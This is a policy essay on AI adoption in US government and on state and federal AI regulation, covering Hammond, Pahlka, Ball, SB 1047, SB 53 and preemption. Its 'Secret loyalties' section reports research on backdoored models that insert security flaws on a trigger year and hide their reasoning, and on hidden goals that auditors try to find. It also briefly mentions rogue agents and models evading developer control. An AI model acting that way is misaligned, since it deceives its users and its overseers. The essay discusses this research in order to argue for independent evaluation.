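In his "Ninety-five Theses on AI" of 2024, Hammond wrote that bureaucracies will need "firmware-level" reforms to civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure. Firmware is the basic software built into a device, which installing a new app doesn't change. Slackfeed's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025) reprints the passage, which also calls for Congress to legislate at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. The theses only name the four areas, and the detail comes from his testimony and from Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity*, a panel discussion from before the federal staff cuts of 2025. His fellow panellist was Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America* and came to the subject from the left.

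They agreed that civil service managers can dismiss a poor performer in theory, but that doing so takes so much time that they can do little else. Hammond favoured Schedule F, a plan to remove job protections from officials in policy posts, and hoped it would bring in people like the founders of successful technology companies. Hammond, who is Canadian, pointed out that a parliamentary majority can close one ministry and open another. Pahlka replied that Schedule F applies only in certain situations, creates no real system of accountability and makes it riskier for officials to report scientific findings. Her argument is stronger, because a power to replace officials who influence policy does little about people who do no work in other jobs, such as payroll.

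She also said that when the White House told agencies to hire AI specialists, the agencies had no idea what to use them for, because nobody there was in charge of a whole system or understood how it worked. She would hire product managers first. Hammond's proposal to Congress was to survey the federal workforce, just under three million people by his count, to find out which jobs AI could help with and where the law would have to change.

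Hammond complains that agencies repeat one another's procurement checks. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, vets providers to a common standard so that every agency can buy from them. Hammond would vet the most common AI services the same way, so that each agency's chief AI officer could concentrate on custom-built systems.

A better approval process may not be enough, though. Pahlka describes an Air Force project to put new software on the satellites that run GPS. The contract required a large piece of connecting software that slowed messages so much that the link between ground station and satellite timed out. Everyone believed that Congress had demanded it, but a friend of hers traced the requirement back and found that the law only told agencies to have a plan for their technology. Guidance written under that law had suggested the connecting software. The suggestion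 became stricter as it passed through the Defense Department's rules and then the Air Force's, and it was compulsory by the time it reached the contract. The satellites went up with the old software. Pahlka calls this tightening of rules a "cascade of rigidity", and because of it Congress can write a sensible, flexible law and still get a bad contract.

Administrative procedure covers the steps an agency must complete before it can act. Pahlka wanted to reform the Paperwork Reduction Act, which she thought created more paperwork. Hammond supported her but compared the whole system to a Hydra that grows three heads for every one you cut off. He wanted language models to read the entire Code of Federal Regulations and identify rules that are redundant or needlessly burdensome. The Mercatus Center tried a cruder version in 2014, when it counted words such as "shall". Hammond thought better tools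 would let the government repeal twenty rules for each new one.

Rules that require faxing show why this might work. Officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services spent four years trying to remove them. They would repeal one, and two years later it would be back, because they had missed another provision that it referred to. A model that can follow every cross-reference would help a lot, and a lawyer could check its answer. Deciding whether to repeal a rule that protects somebody is a different problem, and a ratio of twenty rules repealed for each one added does not help with it.

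Hammond's most radical proposals concern agency structure. He argues that when a public system is badly broken, building a new one beside it, as private companies do, is usually easier than repairing it. He thinks giving officials AI assistants would not be enough to handle a flood of new drugs, and he would want a new process that might employ very few people. He knows this is politically hard. Senator Todd Young proposed a separate $100 billion directorate for applied research at the National Science Foundation. Former heads of the foundation and university presidents campaigned against it, and by Hammond's account Congress passed something much weaker.

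Pahlka did not object to building in parallel, but warned that it is "a very bloody process" unless someone manages it well. Hammond expects AI to push government towards either reform or collapse, but the pandemic suggests a third possibility, that government systems could go on working badly for years. State unemployment systems failed publicly, with queues around the block and websites that closed at five o'clock, and afterwards most states paid their contractors more to run much the same systems.

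### More checks, more failures

Hammond also argues in his theses that extra layers of process and oversight on public-sector AI "tangibly" raise the risk of "systemic government failure", a claim many supporters of AI safety would find odd. His reasoning is that anything that delays the government's own AI lets the backlog from the flood of filings grow.

Hammond particularly objected to a directive from President Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run. He told the Statecraft panel that it put every use of AI through four consultations, including tools agencies were already using, such as translation software. The Postal Service apparently had to make sure that its system for routing letters did not affect anyone's rights. Hammond would rather ask each chief AI officer, "What did you automate today?" He was more cautious in his 2023 testimony,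 where he thought the new AI governance boards inside agencies could speed things up through coordination or waste time on the "phantom risks" of basic machine learning.

He is probably right about the letters. But the same argument would also justify removing the check on a system that decides whether Medicare pays for an operation. That check guards against a different failure, the government making thousands of wrong decisions very quickly. An officer who has to report what he automated today has a strong incentive to start with whatever is easiest and no incentive to ask whether it works.

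Shortly after leaving the White House, Ball told 80,000 Hours that some obstacles to AI adoption in government are necessary and some are not. He counted data privacy rules and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets members of the public request government records, among the unnecessary ones. An official's question to a chatbot may count as such a record, even though it is closer to thinking aloud to a colleague. So young staff use AI on their personal accounts, where nobody sees it. If that is common, the law is producing less openness than it would with a narrow exemption, and government business is also going through consumer software.

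He also briefly mentioned procurement and described an accounting problem. Agencies that had cut staff still had money from Congress, which could have paid for AI to do some of the former employees' work. But AI is paid for out of the IT budget, and the agencies could not transfer the money there.

Ball never said which frictions are necessary. When Rob Wiblin asked for examples, Ball gave only unnecessary ones. This omission matters because "data privacy types of rules" could mean a pointless form or the law that keeps tax returns from the police. Ball was also much calmer than Hammond about the delay. He expects government to lag and suspects that most Americans want it to. He doubts that they are wise to want this, but says it isn't his decision.

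Hammond proposes to address the FOIA problem by automating agencies' responses. He told the subcommittee that AI agents will soon file and appeal requests by themselves, and that agencies will need their own software to find and release the documents. He thinks this could eventually make government more open, if agencies can cope with the period when only requesters have the software.

### Getting to Estonia

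Political scientists use "getting to Denmark" as shorthand for building an honest, well-run state, but Hammond now says "getting to Estonia". The Forethought interview describes his model for governing after AGI as Estonia's "government-as-API". An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another, so a government built this way offers its services to software as well as to people who fill in forms.

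Estonia can do this, according to The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, because it has a compulsory digital identity and X-Road, a system through which separate databases exchange information. In a simplified example, a mother applies for child benefit without having to provide a birth certificate. The benefits office's software sends a request through X-Road to the population register, which checks that the office is entitled to the information and sends it back. Private companies, such as banks and start-ups, can also build services on X-Road. Hammond describes the whole system as running on a blockchain, but the important feature is that X-Road connects the databases while leaving them where they are.

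Statecraft's *How to Digitize the Government* reports that Estonians file their taxes in minutes, never have to give the state the same information twice and can see each time the government looks at their data. Being able to see this matters most for anyone who worries about surveillance, because they can find out if an official has snooped on them, even though it doesn't prevent the snooping.

Estonia is trying to fit AI agents into the same system. Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* explains that an agent would have its own identity with limited powers. Its owner might let it read data but not change anything, or make payments only up to a fixed amount. This suits the world of AI agents Hammond describes well, because it settles who is acting for whom before a dispute begins. Defense One (2025) reported that Prime Minister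 Michal thinks AI will require completely rethinking how government is structured, not just buying new tools. His government contributed to a white paper on using agents to draft laws and carry them out.

These are still mostly plans. Estonia has so far shown that a small country can run an efficient digital state with ordinary software, but it hasn't yet shown this with AI. Its identity card would also be very hard for the United States to copy. The United States has no compulsory national ID and relies on Social Security numbers, which date from 1936 and which, Hammond says, have all been hacked. The common interface and the visible log of who looked at what would be easiest to copy, because a federal agency could adopt both without waiting for Congress to create an ID card that many conservatives would hate.

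### What had happened by late 2026

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies, as far as possible, give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. It also proposed a common set of tools for buying AI, under the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, and called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks.

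The federal government bought AI quickly. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, reports that in August 2025 the GSA signed government-wide agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. OMB issued two memoranda, one to speed up the use of AI and one to simplify its procurement. Some departments gave frontier models to all their staff. Officials use them to do background research, write first drafts of memos and letters, and summarize bills.

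This is close to the common approval that Hammond asked for in 2023, so he can claim some success on procurement. But it is not firmware-level reform, because a department can put a chatbot on every desk and keep the same forms, number of signatures and queue. Testing his argument would require comparing waiting times, backlogs and error rates before and after, rather than counting licences.

Testing has gone much worse. The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.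 The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear it will soften the centre's findings.

Even a well-funded centre would have trouble testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such tests can miss serious mistakes that an agent makes on the way to the right result. In June 2026 the administration announced that it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking skills for voluntary tests before release. But The Straits Times' *Trump's tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents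 go rogue* reported that the administration had not explained how the tests would work and that they would cover only a few models.

The staff cuts are a harder test for Hammond because he had been hopeful about them. When the host of the Statecraft panel closed by asking for a reason to be optimistic, Hammond named Elon Musk's planned government efficiency commission, which became the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Pahlka named Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free tax-filing service, and estimated that about 90 per cent of its users gave it five stars. The Trump administration later dropped Direct File for the 2026 filing season.

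Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argues that DOGE resembled the effort on the centre-right and the left to make the bureaucracy more effective, but was fundamentally different. This is a critic's opinion, but Ball's budget problem supports it, because an agency that loses people and cannot spend their salaries on software has less of both. The testing centre lost staff just as demand for its work rose. On balance the cuts probably reduced capacity, at least at first, though the evidence comes from a few cases and some agencies may have lost people they did not need. The cuts also reversed the order in Hammond's testimony, which was to find out what AI could do before deciding where people were still necessary.

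Whether faster adoption widens surveillance depends a lot on what an agency adopts. Using a model to summarise a bill gives the government no new information about anyone, but using one to read tax, health and immigration records together could reveal a great deal. Privacy rules are one of the few barriers to that, so Ball's complaint about them needs more detail than he gave. There is already some reason to worry. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's relationship with the government broke down after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal doesn't prove that any such programme existed, but it does show that a company's terms of use were setting limits that most people would expect the law to set.

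Hammond would also use AI to monitor officials. In 2023 he suggested an "Inspector General-GPT" that would let Congress follow an agency's work almost in real time, since most of that work is already in machine-readable files. This would improve oversight, provided that Congress controls the tool and the agency's leaders cannot use it to hunt for disloyal staff.

### Secret loyalties

Dillingham and his co-authors at FAI give the sharpest warning about government AI, which is that models may have hidden objectives. They borrow a classification of these objectives from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. A model may have a general ideological bias, a backdoor that makes it do something covert when a particular trigger appears, or a secret loyalty that leads it to favour some person or organisation whenever it gets the chance.

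They rely on two experiments. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this out failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning instead. In the other experiment, teams of auditors tried to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not. The researchers planted the flaws themselves in both cases, so the experiments show that such flaws are possible and hard to find, but not that any model in government has one.

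Dillingham and colleagues worry more about the executive branch than about a foreign power or an AI company. The executive has every reason to look for a model that secretly favours China or OpenAI, but not for one that favours the president or a senior official. It also controls contracts, chip export licences and antitrust cases that matter enormously to developers. Nobody has to give an order, because companies are good at guessing what a regulator would like. Another version of the article, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model could also be used to shape it.

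Their remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress. It could sit in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science. It would test the models that officials use and publish the results where possible. They think an office like CAISI, which sits inside the Commerce Department and reports informally to the White House, is not enough.

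Since Congress is slow, they also want independent researchers to start testing the commercial models now. This part of the plan is weak by their own evidence, because outside researchers can usually only question a model, which is what the unsuccessful audit team did. They suggest that a company that accepts such audits could truthfully tell an official that the audits would reveal any hidden loyalty, but this would not be true unless the auditors had access to the weights and training data.

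None of them asks the government to adopt AI more slowly. But Hammond cited their work in November 2026 when he warned against "untested" agents on government systems, and requiring tests first adds the kind of process he objected to in 2024. The two positions can be compatible. One thorough test for all agencies, modeled on FedRAMP, is much less work than four consultations for each use, and it checks for hidden loyalties, which a form about letter routing would never reveal. The test has to be good, because when every office relies on the same few models, a hidden loyalty it misses will reach all of them.

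Until a suitable evaluator exists, the warning applies most to agents that can move money, change records or decide cases. A person still reads what a drafting assistant writes, so drafting assistants seem safe to adopt sooner. Dillingham and his co-authors are uneasy even about these, because a staffer who asks for policy options will see one of them first, and a small bias in the order could affect thousands of memos without anyone noticing.

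## The case against regulating AI before harm appears

Ball thinks most laws on the companies that build AI come too early. Such laws affect everyone who uses the companies' products, while a rule that makes agencies test AI before using it binds only the government. He made his fullest case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, when Rob Wiblin pressed him on why someone who expects such large changes from AI wants so little control over them.

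Ball's argument starts from his view that we are far from understanding "the shape of the problem". His best example is how AI systems will learn on the job. A person in the cab of an unfamiliar digger can work out the controls by trial and error, but the models of 2025 were bad at this. Engineers might fix it by letting a model take in far more text at once, enough to keep a record of everything it has tried. The model would stay the same, so a safety test done before its release would still apply. Or they might let a model rewrite its own internal parameters as it works, in which case the model in use in June would no longer be the one tested in March. Ball doesn't know which it will be, and he doesn't want a law that assumes either. This counts heavily against detailed technical rules but much less against simple ones. A company can report a serious accident however its models learn, and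 Ball accepts that some measures are good either way.

Ball thinks bad rules are hard to remove, which makes it riskier to regulate in ignorance. He argues that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices make later ones harder to change. He worries most about open models, which anyone can download and alter. If a law made developers liable for whatever people later did with their models, a company that runs its model on its own servers could monitor its users and cut some of them off, but a developer who gives a model away could do neither and would stop releasing them. A few big companies would remain, and legislators would write the next law with those companies in mind. If open models then turned out to have been the best protection against a handful of overly powerful AI companies, hardly anyone would be left to build them. Ball admits that open models might prove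 to be a terrible idea, but he objects to a law settling that question by accident.

But doing nothing also makes some later choices harder. Ball says that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and a company that size would have a lot of influence over any later law.

Ball also sets a higher standard of evidence for laws than for his own choices. He will bet on his forecast in financial markets, but he doesn't think being 60 or 70 per cent confident in it entitles him to impose policies on many other people. He says he would hold back even as "emperor of the world". Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one thing to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball replied that he was partly unwilling to force his views on people and partly afraid of being wrong. But this reasoning has a gap, because people who are quite unsure about the future can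 still think a precaution worthwhile if, for example, they see a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which may be enough to justify a rule.

Ball thinks democratic government is meant to react, and in his experience Washington can hardly work any other way. He makes an exception for quantum computing because researchers are close to mathematically certain that a quantum computer could break today's encryption. They know how much depends on that encryption and can write replacements, so the government has already set standards for them. Ball accepts early action when somebody can describe the threat and the remedy. He thinks biosecurity and cyberdefence come fairly close to meeting that test, but governing AI systems as a whole does not. He adds that AGI will change government itself, and asks why anyone would extend ageing institutions to cover AGI. However, if officials adopt AI as slowly as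 he expects, the new institutions may take a long time to develop.

Finally, Ball fears that interest groups will use a regulator for their own ends. He expects teachers, actors and therapists to fight to keep AI out of their work, and an office meant to guard against engineered pandemics could end up protecting their jobs. He points to Nevada and Illinois, which barred chatbots from providing mental health services. These laws show that professions will seek protection, but they also weaken his point, because neither state needed a frontier AI regulator to pass them. Ball grants that some of these protections might be healthy and wants legislators to choose them deliberately.

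### SB 1047

Ball first used these arguments against SB 1047, a February 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, describes duties on the developers of "covered models" and on the cloud companies that supply the computing power to train them. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week the bill appeared, Ball wrote that it applied the precautionary principle to all AI development and would effectively outlaw new open source models. Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) carries a shorter version of his argument. He objected that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability", when it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose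 tool.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the May 2024 version of the bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not contribute to large-scale harm. A developer can give that assurance after careful testing without promising that nothing will ever go wrong, so "guarantee" was a strong word for the requirement.

The bill's authors kept amending it, and by the end Ball thought there was a plausible case for it. He still moderately opposed it because he thought the liability rules were premature and disliked the compute threshold. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on Lawfare's podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test" for membership in the AI safety community.

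About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was close. That and conversations with the bill's supporters led him to back its milder successor, SB 53, the following year. He told 80,000 Hours that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is true, but a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if the bill had been wise, because a disaster with a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year doesn't happen in most years.

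### Discrimination laws and rules for the physical world

The argument from ignorance fits SB 1047 better than it fits laws on algorithmic discrimination, because legislators already know what discrimination looks like. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) attacked algorithmic discrimination bills before about a dozen state legislatures. Colorado had passed the first in May 2024. Its main duty was to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination by "high-risk" systems (Xikis, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*). These were systems that influence major decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit (Complete Colorado, *Senate Bill 205*, 2025).

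Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* objects that the law defined high-risk so vaguely that software that only filters out incomplete job applications might count. It also objects to the law's "disparate impact" standard, under which unequal results can be enough to show discrimination, whereas most discrimination cases in Colorado require proof of intent.

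That second objection is a problem for Ball. He opposes new discrimination laws partly because he thinks existing law can handle most problems with AI. But a hiring program has no intentions, so if it rejects far more women than men and nobody meant it to, a law that requires proof of intent may not cover the case. A legislator could reasonably decide that unequal results alone shouldn't create liability, but that is a judgement about fairness, and waiting for the technology to mature won't settle it.

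Most of the rules Ball dislikes for the physical world are old ones. He wants to remove them so that robots, self-driving cars and drones can be used, and his proposal goes well beyond faster permits. His example is a workplace safety rule that requires a person to inspect a construction site, when a drone or a robot dog could do it for much less. Hammond's "jubilee" has a similar aim.

Rules like this are good evidence of lock-in, since they remain in force even though a machine can now do the work. But they are poor evidence against precaution, because they were written after the harm appeared. Builders were falling off scaffolding long before anyone required an inspection. If rules that follow harm also get stuck, waiting for harm does not prevent lock-in, and legislators need some way to make rules expire.

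### Preemption

Ball has wanted Congress to block state AI laws for most of the time he has written about them. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) argued that any regulation of the models themselves should be federal. The usual reason is that a developer trains a model in one state and sells it in all of them. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) argues that the strictest state could therefore set the national standard, though people in other states never voted for it. Ball answered the complaint that states must act because Congress won't in an op-ed for The Hill, arguing that Congress had considered regulating models and chosen not to. But Congress often does nothing because its members can't agree, so its inaction is weak evidence of a deliberate choice.

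Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the industry's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The figure overstates the problem. Ball and Rozenshtein noted that many such bills do minor things, like set up a committee.

Preemption is hard to reconcile with Ball's first premise. If nobody knows the right rules, there is a good case for letting fifty states try different ones. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, made this case at a panel in December 2026, calling the states "laboratories of democracy". An essay in Lawfare counters that states do not run proper experiments, because they don't state a hypothesis, collect data and repeat the trial, and that their laws tend to stay in force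 unless they have an expiry date. If Chilson is right that the strictest state's rule applies to everyone, the experiment also has no control group.

Ball drafted his own bill in late 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year "learning period" in which states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and the common law would still apply to AI. In exchange, large developers would have to publish certain safety documents. Ball's reason is that AI is "too nascent for novel statute". He concedes to Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law, that preempting state laws works best where people already agree on the right rules, which they don't for AI.

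In 2024 he wanted preemption to stop state safety bills like SB 1047. He later told 80,000 Hours that he was now much less concerned about frontier safety laws than about occupational licensing and similar protections.

Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws and has passed nothing. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked most state laws written for AI without putting federal rules in their place. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Republicans cut the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money before the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December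 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Just Security objects that the White House proposal uses phrases such as "undue burden", which have no settled meaning in preemption law, so judges would have to decide which state laws survive. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, says the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

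The most serious attempt at preemption began with the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it would have preempted California's laws on training data and watermarking for three years, along with the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against the freeze from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If so, a freeze also relies on an early prediction of how the technology will develop.

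Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

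Neither Ball nor the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) appears to have taken a public position on the moratorium vote, the executive order, the White House framework or the FRONTIER Act. Ball was working in the White House when the Senate voted on the moratorium. The best guide to what he wanted is his own bill, which FAI also posted, and none of the federal attempts matches it. The moratorium was longer and broader than his proposal and offered no disclosure in return. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to legislate on discrimination, pricing and mental health, three of the four subjects in his bill. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that worked with Ball on private oversight, welcomed the act, but he had moved to OpenAI by then, so its support isn't evidence of his view.

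Preemption may also disappoint its supporters, because a single national rule could be strict. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that would favour pauses in AI development. A bad federal law would be much harder to escape than a bad law in Colorado, which a company can sometimes avoid by leaving the state.

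### Whether to act or wait

Wiblin replied to Ball that a government that waits until it can see a problem clearly may act too late. Rules take time to write and enforce, and starting a little early lets officials see how they work and improve them each year. AI also changes so fast that the problem may never become clear. Some harms, such as a pandemic, can't be undone, and Ball himself mocks the idea that suing a terrorist who starts one is an answer.

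A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a threat is real, *q* the chance that the government notices it in time, *H* the harm and *L* the cost of a wrong rule. Waiting goes badly when the threat is real and the government misses it, an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Acting early goes badly when there was no threat, an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. So acting early is better when

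*p*(1 − *q*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*L*

The figures below are the author's illustration and are not estimates of any real risk. They start from *p* = 0.1, *H* = 1000 and *L* = 10.

| Case | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.8 | 20 | 9 | Act |
| *q* = 0.95 | 5 | 9 | Wait |
| *q* = 0.95, but *L* falls to 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Act |
| *q* = 0.8, but *L* rises to 50 | 20 | 45 | Wait |

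In the first two cases, both sides agree that the threat is probably not real and agree on how bad it would be, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much warning there will be. The break-even point is *q* = 0.91. In the other two cases, the answer changes with how much damage a wrong rule would do, which depends largely on how easily legislators can repeal it. Ball's lock-in argument amounts to a claim that *L* is large.

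The formula favours early action by assuming that the early rule would prevent all the harm. If legislators know so little about the threat that their rule would prevent only 40 per cent of it, the 20 in the first row becomes 8 and waiting is the better choice. Someone who thinks the harm could be human extinction will use a far larger *H*, and then even a very good chance of a timely warning may not justify waiting.

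The best evidence on whether AI regulation can be reversed comes from Colorado. McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* reports that the state senate rejected a bill to soften the state's AI law in May 2025. Legislators later delayed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court ruled. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, add that it also drops the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

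Colorado replaced the country's first broad AI law within two years, before the original took effect. This suggests that *L* is smaller than Ball fears, at least when large companies and the federal government want a law gone. But this is only one case, and perhaps an easy one, because a law that has never been in force has no inspectors or compliance consultants whose jobs depend on it. Ball's argument is mostly about what happens once those people are in place. Colorado's reversal is also a problem for supporters of early rules, who need the rules to still exist when the danger comes.

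The evidence on warning time supports Ball's case less well. The model that changed his mind came out about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, and California then took roughly another year to pass SB 53. *q* has to account for both how quickly Ball noticed and how slowly the law followed. In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 to make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026, even after that year's incidents with AI agents.

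An expiry date would partly address both worries, since it limits the harm from a wrong rule without requiring anyone to wait. Ball's bill ends the learning period, which limits the states, after three years, but keeps the disclosure duties on developers in force "in perpetuity". He presumably thinks those duties are mild enough to be safe. But if lock-in is as serious as he says, they should probably expire too, and expiry dates would make stricter early rules less risky than he assumes.

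## The rules they accept: disclosure, private oversight and liability

Ball would keep disclosure duties without an expiry date because he thinks they are useful however AI turns out. He and Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, disagreed with Ball about the bill, but they agreed that nobody could say whether the next ten years of AI would matter about as much as word processing or would produce something more capable than people.

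Ball and Kokotajlo start from the fact that a few companies do the most advanced research and rarely publish it. These companies say that AI policy should be decided democratically, but voters can't do this if they don't know what exists. They might support a law that makes things worse, or do nothing when they should act. Ball and Kokotajlo also feared that a company could build an enormously powerful system and tell only a few senior officials, which they thought would be incompatible with republican government. Someone who expects no catastrophe can share this worry.

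Disclosure also looks good when weighing whether to act or wait, because it raises *q*, the chance that a government notices a threat in time. That makes it especially valuable to people like Ball, who intend to wait. But officials also have to act on what they learn, and Congress had not yet done so after the agent incidents of 2026.

The article proposes four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

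1. A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It need not explain how it got there, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
2. It publishes the document that sets out how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's "model spec" or Anthropic's "constitution". Users can then tell a fault from intended behaviour.
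3. It publishes its "safety case", the argument for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed. No official has to approve it.
4. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

For the fourth measure, they recommended starting from the final wording of SB 1047, so Ball was willing to keep part of a bill he opposed. Incident reporting is not on the list, but Ball supports SB 53, which requires it.

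People who expect different things from AI do agree here, though the first alarming disclosure may end that agreement. If a company publishes a safety case that most experts find unconvincing, someone who fears extinction will want the government to stop the release, and the 2024 proposal gives it no power to do so. Ball could reply that outside criticism will improve the safety case, but the company can still release the model before that happens.

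### What California and New York require

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made much of this compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), all these developers must post a "transparency report" that gives a model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions.

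Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. They must follow the framework they publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

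It is weaker than the 2024 proposal because it doesn't require a model specification, and because the public report is due when a model is released rather than when its developer first notices what the model can do. State officials may learn more from the risk assessments, but voters, whom Ball and Kokotajlo most wanted to inform, may not.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also broader than Ball's. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control, while Ball's definition is limited to human misuse. He backed the law anyway, so he seems willing to accept disclosure about loss of control even though he thinks it unlikely.

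The fines are small. An analysis for the California Legislature puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the higher tier, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because they then have fewer promises to break. Publication should partly correct this, since journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, but most readers may struggle to tell a vague plan from a careful one.

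The law has some protection against going out of date. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. This review is a weaker protection than an expiry date, because the old definitions stay in force if legislators ignore the advice.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also frontier safety laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. New York allows them 72 hours to report, whereas California allows 15 days unless a life is in immediate danger. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. These differences create extra legal work, but a developer could meet both deadlines by following the shorter one.

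### Choosing companies or choosing models

SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties. Ball objects to the compute test. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out his own scheme, he argues that a threshold fixed to a model soon stops describing the frontier.

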